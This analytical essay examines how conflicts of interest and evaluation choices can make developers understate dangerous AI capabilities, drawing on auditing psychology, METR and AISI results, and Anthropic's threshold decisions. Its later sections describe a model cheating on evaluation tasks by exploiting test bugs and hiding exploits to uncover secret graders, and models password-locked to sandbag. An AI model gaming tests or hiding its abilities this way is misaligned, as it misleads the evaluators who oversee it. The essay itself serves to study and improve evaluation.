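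This experiment is probably the laboratory evidence most relevant to AI evaluation, because the participants were experienced, used structured scoring rules, and judged people who might do serious harm. But it compared two partisan groups, so we can't tell from it how far either was from a neutral expert. It also differs from AI evaluation in that the experts believed they were part of an adversarial process, in which the other side could hire someone to challenge them. An AI evaluator may feel less pressure to take a side, but there is usually no opposing expert to correct the result.

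According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognize the bias in themselves after Murrie and Boccaccini let them see how their scores compared.

### Can people set a role aside when asked to?

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this question. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five descriptions of companies whose accounts fell into gray areas of the rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference. The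 auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

An eight-point difference is modest, but the experiment put little pressure on the auditors. No money depended on their answers, and nobody had to face the imaginary client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the scandal over its client Enron. Neither age nor years of experience affected their answers.

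In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same report on a fictional company, and the advisers gave their clients an opinion of its value. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a private estimate, having been told to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of experts.

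The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, the sellers' advisers said about $0.9 million upward and the buyers' advisers about $0.1 million downward. The bias they admitted to accounts for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win further business from the client. Each combination of pay and side had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. It does show that bias can arise without a financial stake, since advisers on a fixed fee gained nothing by favoring their client. A third experiment, with another 112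 people and fixed pay for every adviser, produced the same kind of gap, with estimates of $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Letting advisers get to know their clients did not significantly widen it.

If this carries over to AI, evaluators on a fixed salary with no company shares could still favor the developer because they see themselves as working for it. The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The advisers in the second and third experiments had just taken a partisan position in public, and they may have wanted to stay consistent with it. The reward for accuracy was also tiny compared with the value of a professional's reputation. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge that nobody in their experiments risked punishment for fraud. The auditor experiment resembles AI evaluation most closely of the three, and its effect was the weakest.

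### How auditors can drift over several years

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) used such findings to explain the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It argues that small pressures accumulated until slanted judgments felt normal to most auditors, who had not decided to deceive anyone. The paper calls this process moral seduction.

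The pressures came from how the industry worked. A company's managers chose its auditor and could replace one who criticized the accounts. Auditors often later took jobs with their clients. Accounting firms also sold consulting and other services to the companies they audited, and by 1999 non-audit work brought in 66% of the largest firms' revenue.

A hypothetical case in the article shows how an auditor could drift from honest misjudgment into fraud without ever deciding to commit it. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done.

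AI evaluators could face a similar sequence with successive models. If a team has judged one model to be just below a threshold, calling a slightly more capable successor dangerous may imply that the earlier judgment was a close call or a mistake, when the earlier model is already public. The sequence can also move faster than in auditing. Companies publish audited accounts once a year, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart.

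Moore and Tetlock's group also argued that people more readily approve a biased proposal from someone else than make one themselves. This matters for auditors, who usually judge accounts the client has prepared, and would matter for any AI reviewer who receives a draft conclusion from the developer. The later auditor experiment did not support this part of the theory. Participants either made their own valuation first or judged the company's first, and the order had no significant effect.

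The main objection to the theory of moral seduction is that auditors have a lot to lose from a biased audit. Clients pay an accounting firm for its credibility, and a failed audit can lead to lawsuits and lost clients. Professional norms are another check on bias. MacCoun (1998) describes how science relies on "organized skepticism", in which peer review, replication and rival explanations expose biases that researchers cannot see in themselves.

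Moore and colleagues (2006) argue that lawsuits and disgrace are distant and uncertain, while an angry client is an immediate problem. The firm's interests also differ from those of its staff. A large firm can withstand losing one client, but the partner responsible for that client may not recover. Arthur Andersen's internal Professional Standards Group was supposed to keep its auditors honest, but senior leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

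The Andersen example only partly supports the theory. Andersen's internal experts resisted the pressure, so conflicts of interest had not corrupted everyone's judgment. The failure lay with the leaders who had the power to ignore those experts. Direct proof of moral seduction is also hard to find, because people who are sincerely mistaken leave no incriminating memos. In 2006, researchers still disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased audits. Field evidence on paid auditors tests the objection better than the theory alone does.

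The objection is probably weaker for AI evaluations. Replicating a result requires access to the same model, often before release, and the developer controls that access. Reputation is also probably a better check in some domains than in others. If a developer underestimates a model's hacking skill, security researchers may demonstrate the mistake within weeks. But few people can safely or legally check whether a model helps with biological weapons, so an underestimate there may go unnoticed until someone causes harm.

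### Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

One common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. The hope is that readers will discount what a conflicted expert tells them.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In the experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice further. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

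The researchers proposed two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from recipients, and they may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have warned them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice. Disclosure backfired when recipients failed to discount the advice enough. Placing the biased advice next to unbiased advice helped them discount it sufficiently.

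Other laboratory studies found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They argue that many of the favorable results are unrealistic because the experiments made it too obvious that the adviser was deliberately lying. This criticism is fair where bias is unconscious, but it does not settle the disagreement, because Cain also helped write the original studies. Disclosure seems to help in some conditions and hurt in others.

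Disclosing the conflict of interest could have a weaker effect in AI evaluation than in the coin experiment. Most readers of a developer's safety report already know who did the testing, so they learn little from a formal statement. Regulators and specialists also read many such reports and can learn how much to trust each company, although they learn slowly if missed capabilities are rarely discovered. The experiments concern disclosure of the conflict itself, so they are not evidence against publishing the number of attempts, the prompts or the full test records, which would let readers judge the work directly.

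### Teams of experts who care about safety

The experiments mostly measured the judgments of individuals, while AI developers usually rely on teams and committees. Combining several opinions reduces random error but does not reduce a bias the evaluators share. Suppose nine evaluators independently rate a model's danger on a 100-point scale, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 12 points, and each also rates it 6 points too low because they share an employer. Averaging their ratings cuts the standard deviation of the random error to 4 points, which makes the team's answer look more reliable, but the average is still 6 points too low.

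Discussion could make this better or worse. A member who suspects that the model is dangerous has a reason to look for flaws in a negative finding, much as the threatened Cornell students did with the claim about early death. Research reviewed by Moore and colleagues (2006) suggests that people think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to a respected audience whose views they do not know, but drift toward what the audience wants when they know what that is. An evaluation team can often guess whether senior managers want an on-time release.

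Knowing about bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The advisers in the company-valuation experiments expected some bias but corrected for too little of it. It may also be hard to select people who are immune. In *Who is at risk of bias?*, participants' existing attitudes affected how trustworthy and credible they found scientific work, and none of the personality traits tested, including mistrust and intolerance of ambiguity, significantly changed this effect.

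Strong concern about catastrophic harm is a more serious counterweight to bias. Kunda found that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and examine evidence more carefully, and an evaluator has few better reasons to be accurate than the possibility of mass deaths. But extra effort does not always help. Dawson and her coauthors note that paying people for correct answers does little to improve their performance on the card puzzle, whereas wanting to reject the rule helps a great deal.

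Concern for safety can also bias evaluators toward either conclusion. An evaluator who has spent years warning about biological attacks may find a positive result easier to believe and flag a harmless model. Another may be convinced that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of reckless rivals. That evaluator would see a finding that delays the company's model as a setback for safety, and would find it convenient to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

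An experiment like Murrie's could measure how the consequences of a finding bias AI evaluators' judgments. Researchers would give experienced evaluators identical test records, tell a randomly chosen half that a positive finding would delay a release, and tell the rest that it would have no consequences. If the first group reported fewer dangerous capabilities, differences in expertise, access or elicitation could not explain the gap.

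## Where a dangerous capability can be missed in an AI evaluation

An experiment that gave evaluators identical test records would show how they interpret evidence, but evaluators also produce the evidence. They pick the tasks, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and set the criteria for success. Each of these choices can lower the model's score, and an evaluator can usually give a defensible reason for it.

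### Choosing the tasks

A neutral evaluator picks tasks that separate models above the capability threshold from models below it, so some of the tasks must require at least the threshold level of capability. Hard tasks take a long time to build, and evaluators are tempted to keep using the tasks they already have.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled human. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken human contractors eight hours or less. By the middle of the year the best models were reaching 16 hours, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, makes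 a similar complaint about 2025, when frontier models were moving from one hour to four and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. An evaluator who drops three of those 14 tasks as faulty removes about a fifth of the evidence in that range, and may be able to defend each removal. A neutral evaluator would decide what counts as a faulty task before seeing which tasks the model solved.

Evaluators can also play down a high score by objecting that the tasks were unrealistic, and the objection is often valid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. But unrealistic tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks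 can and cannot do*, note that people outside the test may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. An evaluator who objects to unrealistic tasks only after high scores is biased, even though the problem is real.

### How much elicitation is enough

The budget is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. An AI agent works through a task by reading and writing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and evaluators cap the number it may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how this cap affects results on hacking tests in *More compute, more capability*. It found that the best models have a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. (AISI's horizon is stricter than METR's, since it requires success 80% of the time.) One simulated attack on a computer network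 would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI had used the 2.5-million cap in its own earlier estimates. It has no product to release, so this is a case of low elicitation without a commercial stake. AISI stated the cap alongside the result and warned that the cap made the result understate what frontier models can do, which is what a neutral evaluator should do with a limit it cannot avoid.

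Cost is a fairly weak excuse for a low token budget in hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run with a 50-million-token cap, and a maximum below $60. At that average, running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main hacking suite five times would cost about $3,550. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed successes on about 8% of the tasks in the study, which were solved only when the budget rose to 50 million.

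In other fields, a larger token budget may achieve very little. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
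| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two computing benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on those benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so an evaluator who capped the budget there would miss almost no improvement.

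A neutral evaluator therefore raises the token budget until the score stops rising, or reports that it was still rising. McFadyen and her coauthors count growth as weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. The scores of all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking suite were still rising faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

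Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so an evaluator who never raises the token budget will understate each new model's capability by more than the last. AISI found that among models from the past year, the frontier trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Keeping the old budget can still look like good science, because it makes new models comparable with earlier ones, and it involves no new decision that a reviewer could question.

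Evaluators also choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The best-known example of its effect involves an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart recount that it exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a 2024 benchmark. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Recent models may depend less on this kind of help. METR (2026) found that the specialized scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models did no better than METR's default scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That result covers only two models on software tasks, but it is evidence that a better scaffold doesn't always reveal a large hidden ability.

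Evaluators have to ration limited staff time. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR's original time-horizon study spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less work into the others. Nothing suggests that METR was avoiding a result, but a developer could ration effort in the same way and put the least into tests whose positive findings would trigger the most burdensome obligations.

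How much effort evaluators should put into eliciting a capability depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores company policies partly on whether elicitation matches what potential attackers could manage. One developer's policy promised to scale its effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models, and the review gave it 75% on this point because it did not specify those resources. This omission leaves room for bias, because an evaluator who imagines a lone amateur can stop much sooner than one who imagines a state laboratory.

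Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can show that a model lacks an ability. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. This is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages such as a version of the model without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and most of the advantage disappears if an attacker steals the model.

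### Testing with safeguards on or off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that safeguards can hide a large gain in capability. It reports scores for both products, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards, scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect hacking requests and pass them to that older model. A reader who saw only Fable 5's scores would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress in hacking ability.

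Testing a model only with its safeguards on can miss a dangerous capability, which attackers may reach by finding a way around the safeguards. Such testing looks reasonable because most customers will use the protected version, but it shows whether the safeguards work today, not whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, and found that most reported only one set. Google's report on Gemini 1.5, for example, covered only the protected model.

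A neutral evaluator measures ability on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests the model would normally refuse, and then tests the safeguards separately. Anthropic did this when it tested Opus 5 on influence operations. The helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

### How many attempts count

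McFadyen and her coauthors also let models submit more than one answer per task. Counting the best answer instead of the first multiplied scores by 1.11 on FrontierMath and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the multiplier was 2.03 when models were told after each try whether they were right, and 1.39 when they weren't told.

How many tries a model should get depends on the threat. An attacker usually finds out at once whether a computer exploit worked, so a neutral evaluator would give the model feedback and many tries on hacking tasks. Fewer tries would be realistic for growing a pathogen, because the attacker may wait weeks for an unclear answer. A biased evaluator could apply the pathogen limit to hacking tasks and present it as rigorous.

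Rules that guard against lucky successes can also hide a dangerous capability. To compare generations of models, McFadyen's group counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. That rule suits their purpose but would be too strict for a dangerous task. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would pass it only 26% of the time, while an attacker who used the model five times would succeed at least once 67% of the time.

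### Retesting only the unwelcome results

When evaluators retest positive results but not negative ones, each extra confirmation they require makes them more likely to miss a real capability. Suppose a test detects a real capability 80% of the time, with independent errors on each run. If evaluators accept any negative immediately but require two confirmations of a positive, they report the capability only when all three runs detect it, which happens about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

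Running the test three times on every model and following the majority result is fairer than this rule and prevents false alarms almost as well, so concern about false alarms does not justify this rule. If the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, this rule cuts false alarms to about 0.01%, and the majority rule cuts them to 0.7%. The majority rule also raises detection to about 90%.

These figures change if the errors are not independent. A missing tool or a bad prompt will make a capable model fail every time, so repeating the test adds little under either rule, and detection stays closer to 80%. The evaluators then need a different elicitation method. A neutral stopping rule does not depend on whether the result is welcome. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where the estimate is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

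### Which people to compare the model with

METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people. If several people finish the same task, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR's choice is sensible because the times vary so much, but METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary average would increase task lengths by about 25%. A time horizon of 17 hours under the geometric mean would then be about 21 hours under the ordinary average. An evaluator with a threshold at 20 hours could see both results, choose the geometric mean to stay below the threshold, and defend it as a reasonable method.

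Which people a model is compared with can matter more than which average is used. In its card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below the company's own engineers at AI research. Those engineers are the right comparison for judging whether the model could replace them, but it would look stronger next to typical programmers.

Evaluations for biological weapons often measure how much a model helps a novice. In a hypothetical study, novices with only a search engine complete 10% of the steps, those with last year's model complete 30%, and those with the new model complete 40%. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the search engine but only 10 over its predecessor. An evaluator could argue that only the 10 points count because the old model is already public. This comparison is a fair way to estimate the effect of one release, but if every evaluation used it, models could become very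 dangerous in small steps without any of them adding enough to cross the threshold. A neutral evaluator would choose the comparison group when setting the threshold and keep it for later models.

### Explaining failures

A failed run can mean that the model lacks the skill, that a tool crashed, that the model refused, or that it broke the rules. How evaluators classify these runs can greatly change the result, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR published all three figures but considered none a robust measurement.

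METR's usual rule of scoring cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do honest software work, but less sense for testing whether it can hack. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate answers to uncover the secret tests that would grade it. This is a programming failure, but also some evidence that the model can break into systems. An evaluator who applied the usual rule to a hacking threshold could follow the written procedure and still discard the best evidence.

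A neutral evaluator reads the records of successes and failures with equal care, ideally without knowing how each classification will change the final score. In October 2025, AISI described reading such records for AI agents. Outsiders can easily miss it when an evaluator examines successes more closely than failures, because a report that carefully explains away several surprising successes looks more thorough than one that doesn't.

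### Combining mixed evidence

Evaluators with conflicting results have to decide which to believe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, but a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it, and OpenAI had a stake in the conclusion. In an earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities. METR disclosed that it relied on OpenAI in both cases, so readers can allow for it.

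Bias can also enter when evaluators weigh warning signs one at a time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and evaluators find three independent signs, each twice as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one. Any one sign alone raises the probability only to 33%. An evaluator who will report a danger only above 50% could dismiss each sign as inconclusive, even though the three together raise the probability to 67%.

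A neutral evaluator would decide beforehand how much each test counts and would state a probability as well as a verdict, because a verdict alone doesn't show how close the call was. Anthropic's card on Mythos 5 placed the model below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### How late a danger comes to light

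Evaluators who miss a capability in one model may still detect it in the next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. It places danger on a single scale, and evaluators take the highest level that any test has demonstrated as their estimate. Tests above an AI system's true level always fail. Tests below it sometimes detect the danger and sometimes don't, at a rate r that depends on the level. If the threshold is y* and the system's true level has risen to y, the probability that evaluators have not yet noticed the crossing is

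exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If r is a constant k, this simplifies to exp(−k(y − y*)). One level past the threshold, evaluators will have missed the crossing 14% of the time if k is 2 and 61% of the time if k is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 on a scale that ends at 10 and let AI systems rise by one level per time step. Evaluators detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average with the higher rate and 1.5 steps late with the lower rate, where they also never detect it about 8% of the time.

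The researchers then cut r to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for building harder tests. Careful evaluators now miss about 10% of crossings, and the weaker ones miss about 40%:

exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.41.

The weaker evaluators' average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average includes only the crossings they eventually detect, and many that they used to detect late are now never detected. An evaluator's history of prompt warnings is therefore poor evidence that its testing is good.

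In this framework, weak elicitation lowers r everywhere, while reluctance to build hard tests lowers it above the threshold. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a separate barrier. People dismiss an early warning as a false positive, often under a tight deadline, and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. They can underestimate the danger even after a test detects it promptly.

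The numbers in the model are illustrative. The paper does not estimate r for any real evaluation, and it describes several of its assumptions as unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out false positives, so it cannot show whether better detection would produce more of them.

### Measuring what evaluators miss

The most direct method is a backcheck, in which an independent team tries to elicit more capability from the same model. Researchers used backchecks to test pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If the second team elicits more than the first, the first team's elicitation was weak, but that alone does not prove bias.

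Suppose an outside team with the same access, time and budget beats a developer's score by 10 points on a biology test that could trigger safeguards, but by only 2 points on a coding test that triggers nothing. The 8-point difference between those gaps is better evidence of bias than the 10-point gap alone, although the outsiders might simply know more biology. Measuring the gap in the same domain before and after a policy attaches consequences to the results would help rule out that explanation.

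Most existing measures of elicitation gaps don't isolate evaluator bias. *Frontier Lag* (2026) studies the "publication elicitation gap" in academic research. This gap depends on publication delays, researchers' access to models and reporting practices as well as on testing effort, so it can be large even if every researcher is impartial.

A second method is to give evaluators models with a known hidden skill. Researchers can build one by "password-locking" a model, which means training it to answer correctly when a secret password appears in the prompt and badly otherwise. They can then confirm that the skill is there by entering the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a harder version, in which training changes both the model's answers and its internal processing when the password is absent.

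Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of whether evaluators can detect hidden skills, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two with a hidden skill and three without. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading records, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the hidden skills and wrongly suspecting all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

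Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both models with hidden skills. It also improved some of the harmless models, so it was an unreliable way to identify deliberate underperformance. This unreliability matters less for a capability threshold, because the ability counts whatever the reason for the low score. Evaluators who could train the model but skip this step have probably done too little to rule out a capability.

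The game did not test evaluator bias, since the second team had no release to protect, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Researchers could use such models in a randomized experiment on the effect of release delays, but they would need many more of them. An experiment with an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 51% would need each group of evaluators to examine about 40 models with hidden skills. Taylor and colleagues built ten models, including those for a practice round, and had one team of evaluators. They warn that password-locked skills may be easier to recover than skills a model hides without having been deliberately trained to.

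Researchers can also compare evaluators' verdicts with what people discover after release. This works best for hacking, and it requires a frozen copy of the original model because developers update their products. A fair comparison would use only methods that were available at the time, so that evaluators aren't blamed for missing what only a later technique could reveal, such as the scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws. It would also count the cases where outsiders looked hard and found nothing new.

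Statistical checks can look for bunching, an excess of reported results just on the convenient side of a threshold. If nobody is adjusting results, scores very close to a threshold should fall on either side about equally often. Chance alone would then put at least 28 of 40 close scores below the threshold about 0.8% of the time, but at least seven of ten, the same 70% share, about 17% of the time. Bunching can also have innocent causes, such as a developer deliberately training a model to stay under the threshold. The check also requires numerical thresholds, but many AI thresholds are verbal descriptions.

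### Why a run of negative findings proves little

Frontier developers release few models that come close to a given threshold, so even a suspicious-looking record may be weak evidence that an evaluator is biased. Suppose one model in five crosses a threshold, and an evaluator reports ten negatives in a row. About 11% of the time (0.8^10), all ten models would be below the threshold and every negative would be correct.

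Real tests also miss some capabilities, which makes long runs of negatives more common. An impartial evaluator whose test detects 80% of real capabilities would report a positive for 16% of models, and so would report ten negatives in a row 17% of the time. An evaluator with the 51% detection rate from uneven retesting would get ten in a row 34% of the time. Ten straight negatives are only about twice as likely from the biased evaluator, so someone who initially saw a 30% chance of bias should raise that estimate to about 45%.

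A run of negatives from an impartial evaluator becomes less than 5% likely only when it reaches 18 models, and that assumes the models are independent. Successive models from one company share training methods and often the same evaluation team, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would.

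## What AI developers' threshold decisions show

How developers reached particular decisions matters more than a tally of positive and negative findings, which reveals little about bias. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the most direct account of the pressure behind these decisions. He wrote that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow its work, even if no rival did, once it declared that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, one for advanced biological and other weapons and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls."

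The first statement is good evidence, because Karnofsky saw the process from inside and the admission embarrasses his employer. However, it also helped his case, since the pressure was one of his arguments for the revision he was defending. The second statement is weaker evidence, because people judge their own bias badly, as the advisers in the company-valuation experiments did. An evaluator can also be biased without making an unreasonable call, by settling every close call in the same direction.

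The pressure Karnofsky described came with the two higher thresholds, where he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet the security requirements in time except a pause that might last years. He did not describe the same pressure at a lower biological threshold. Anthropic's staff found the safeguards for that threshold demanding but achievable, and he credits the policy with getting them built.

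### The Claude Opus 4.6 decision

In February 2026, shortly before replacing the old policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built tests to rule this out. A low score would show that a model was well short of the threshold, and a high score would call for a closer look. Opus 4.6 scored high on most of the tests.

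| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level AI code | 100× (300× equals about 40 hours of expert work) | 427× with an experimental scaffold, 190× with the standard one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Building software that helps a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | about 22 |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
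| Forecasting, hardest version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex cases | 66% |

The first result shows that a model's score can depend heavily on elicitation. Anthropic equates a 200× speedup with about eight hours of expert work. On its scale, the model's score corresponded to just under one working day with the standard scaffold and more than a working week with the experimental one. The company concluded that its tools, more than the model's basic ability, might be limiting the score.

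Because models now scored too high on the tests for the results to rule anything out, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that each had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it published the result as 0 out of 16.

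Anthropic also based its judgment on staff reports that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities, weigh the organization's priorities, and revise its plans when it learned something new. Records of internal use showed it failing at many tasks that entry-level researchers would find straightforward. The company still called its argument "more tenuous than for any previous model", said the model was in a gray zone, and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

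A positive finding would have required fairly little extra work from Anthropic. This threshold required security measures that were already in place and a written case that the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a report of that kind anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The decision is therefore a poor test of how developers behave when a finding would stop their work, although a positive finding would have brought the more demanding threshold visibly closer.

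### How much the survey could show

METR later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that used the survey, and saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and dropped the objection from its updated review.

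METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still raised other objections to the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have produced the same 0 out of 16 if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. A label above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools, since its own research had found that developers misjudge AI's effect on their work.

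Anthropic had some reason to contact the five, because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle week-long tasks even with help. An impartial evaluator would also have checked the other 11 for the opposite inconsistency, such as calling replacement unlikely but reporting an enormous gain in productivity. Estimates of that gain across the whole group ranged from 30% to 700%. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five to change their answers, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

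METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged that the published evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also saw a gap in Anthropic's argument, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

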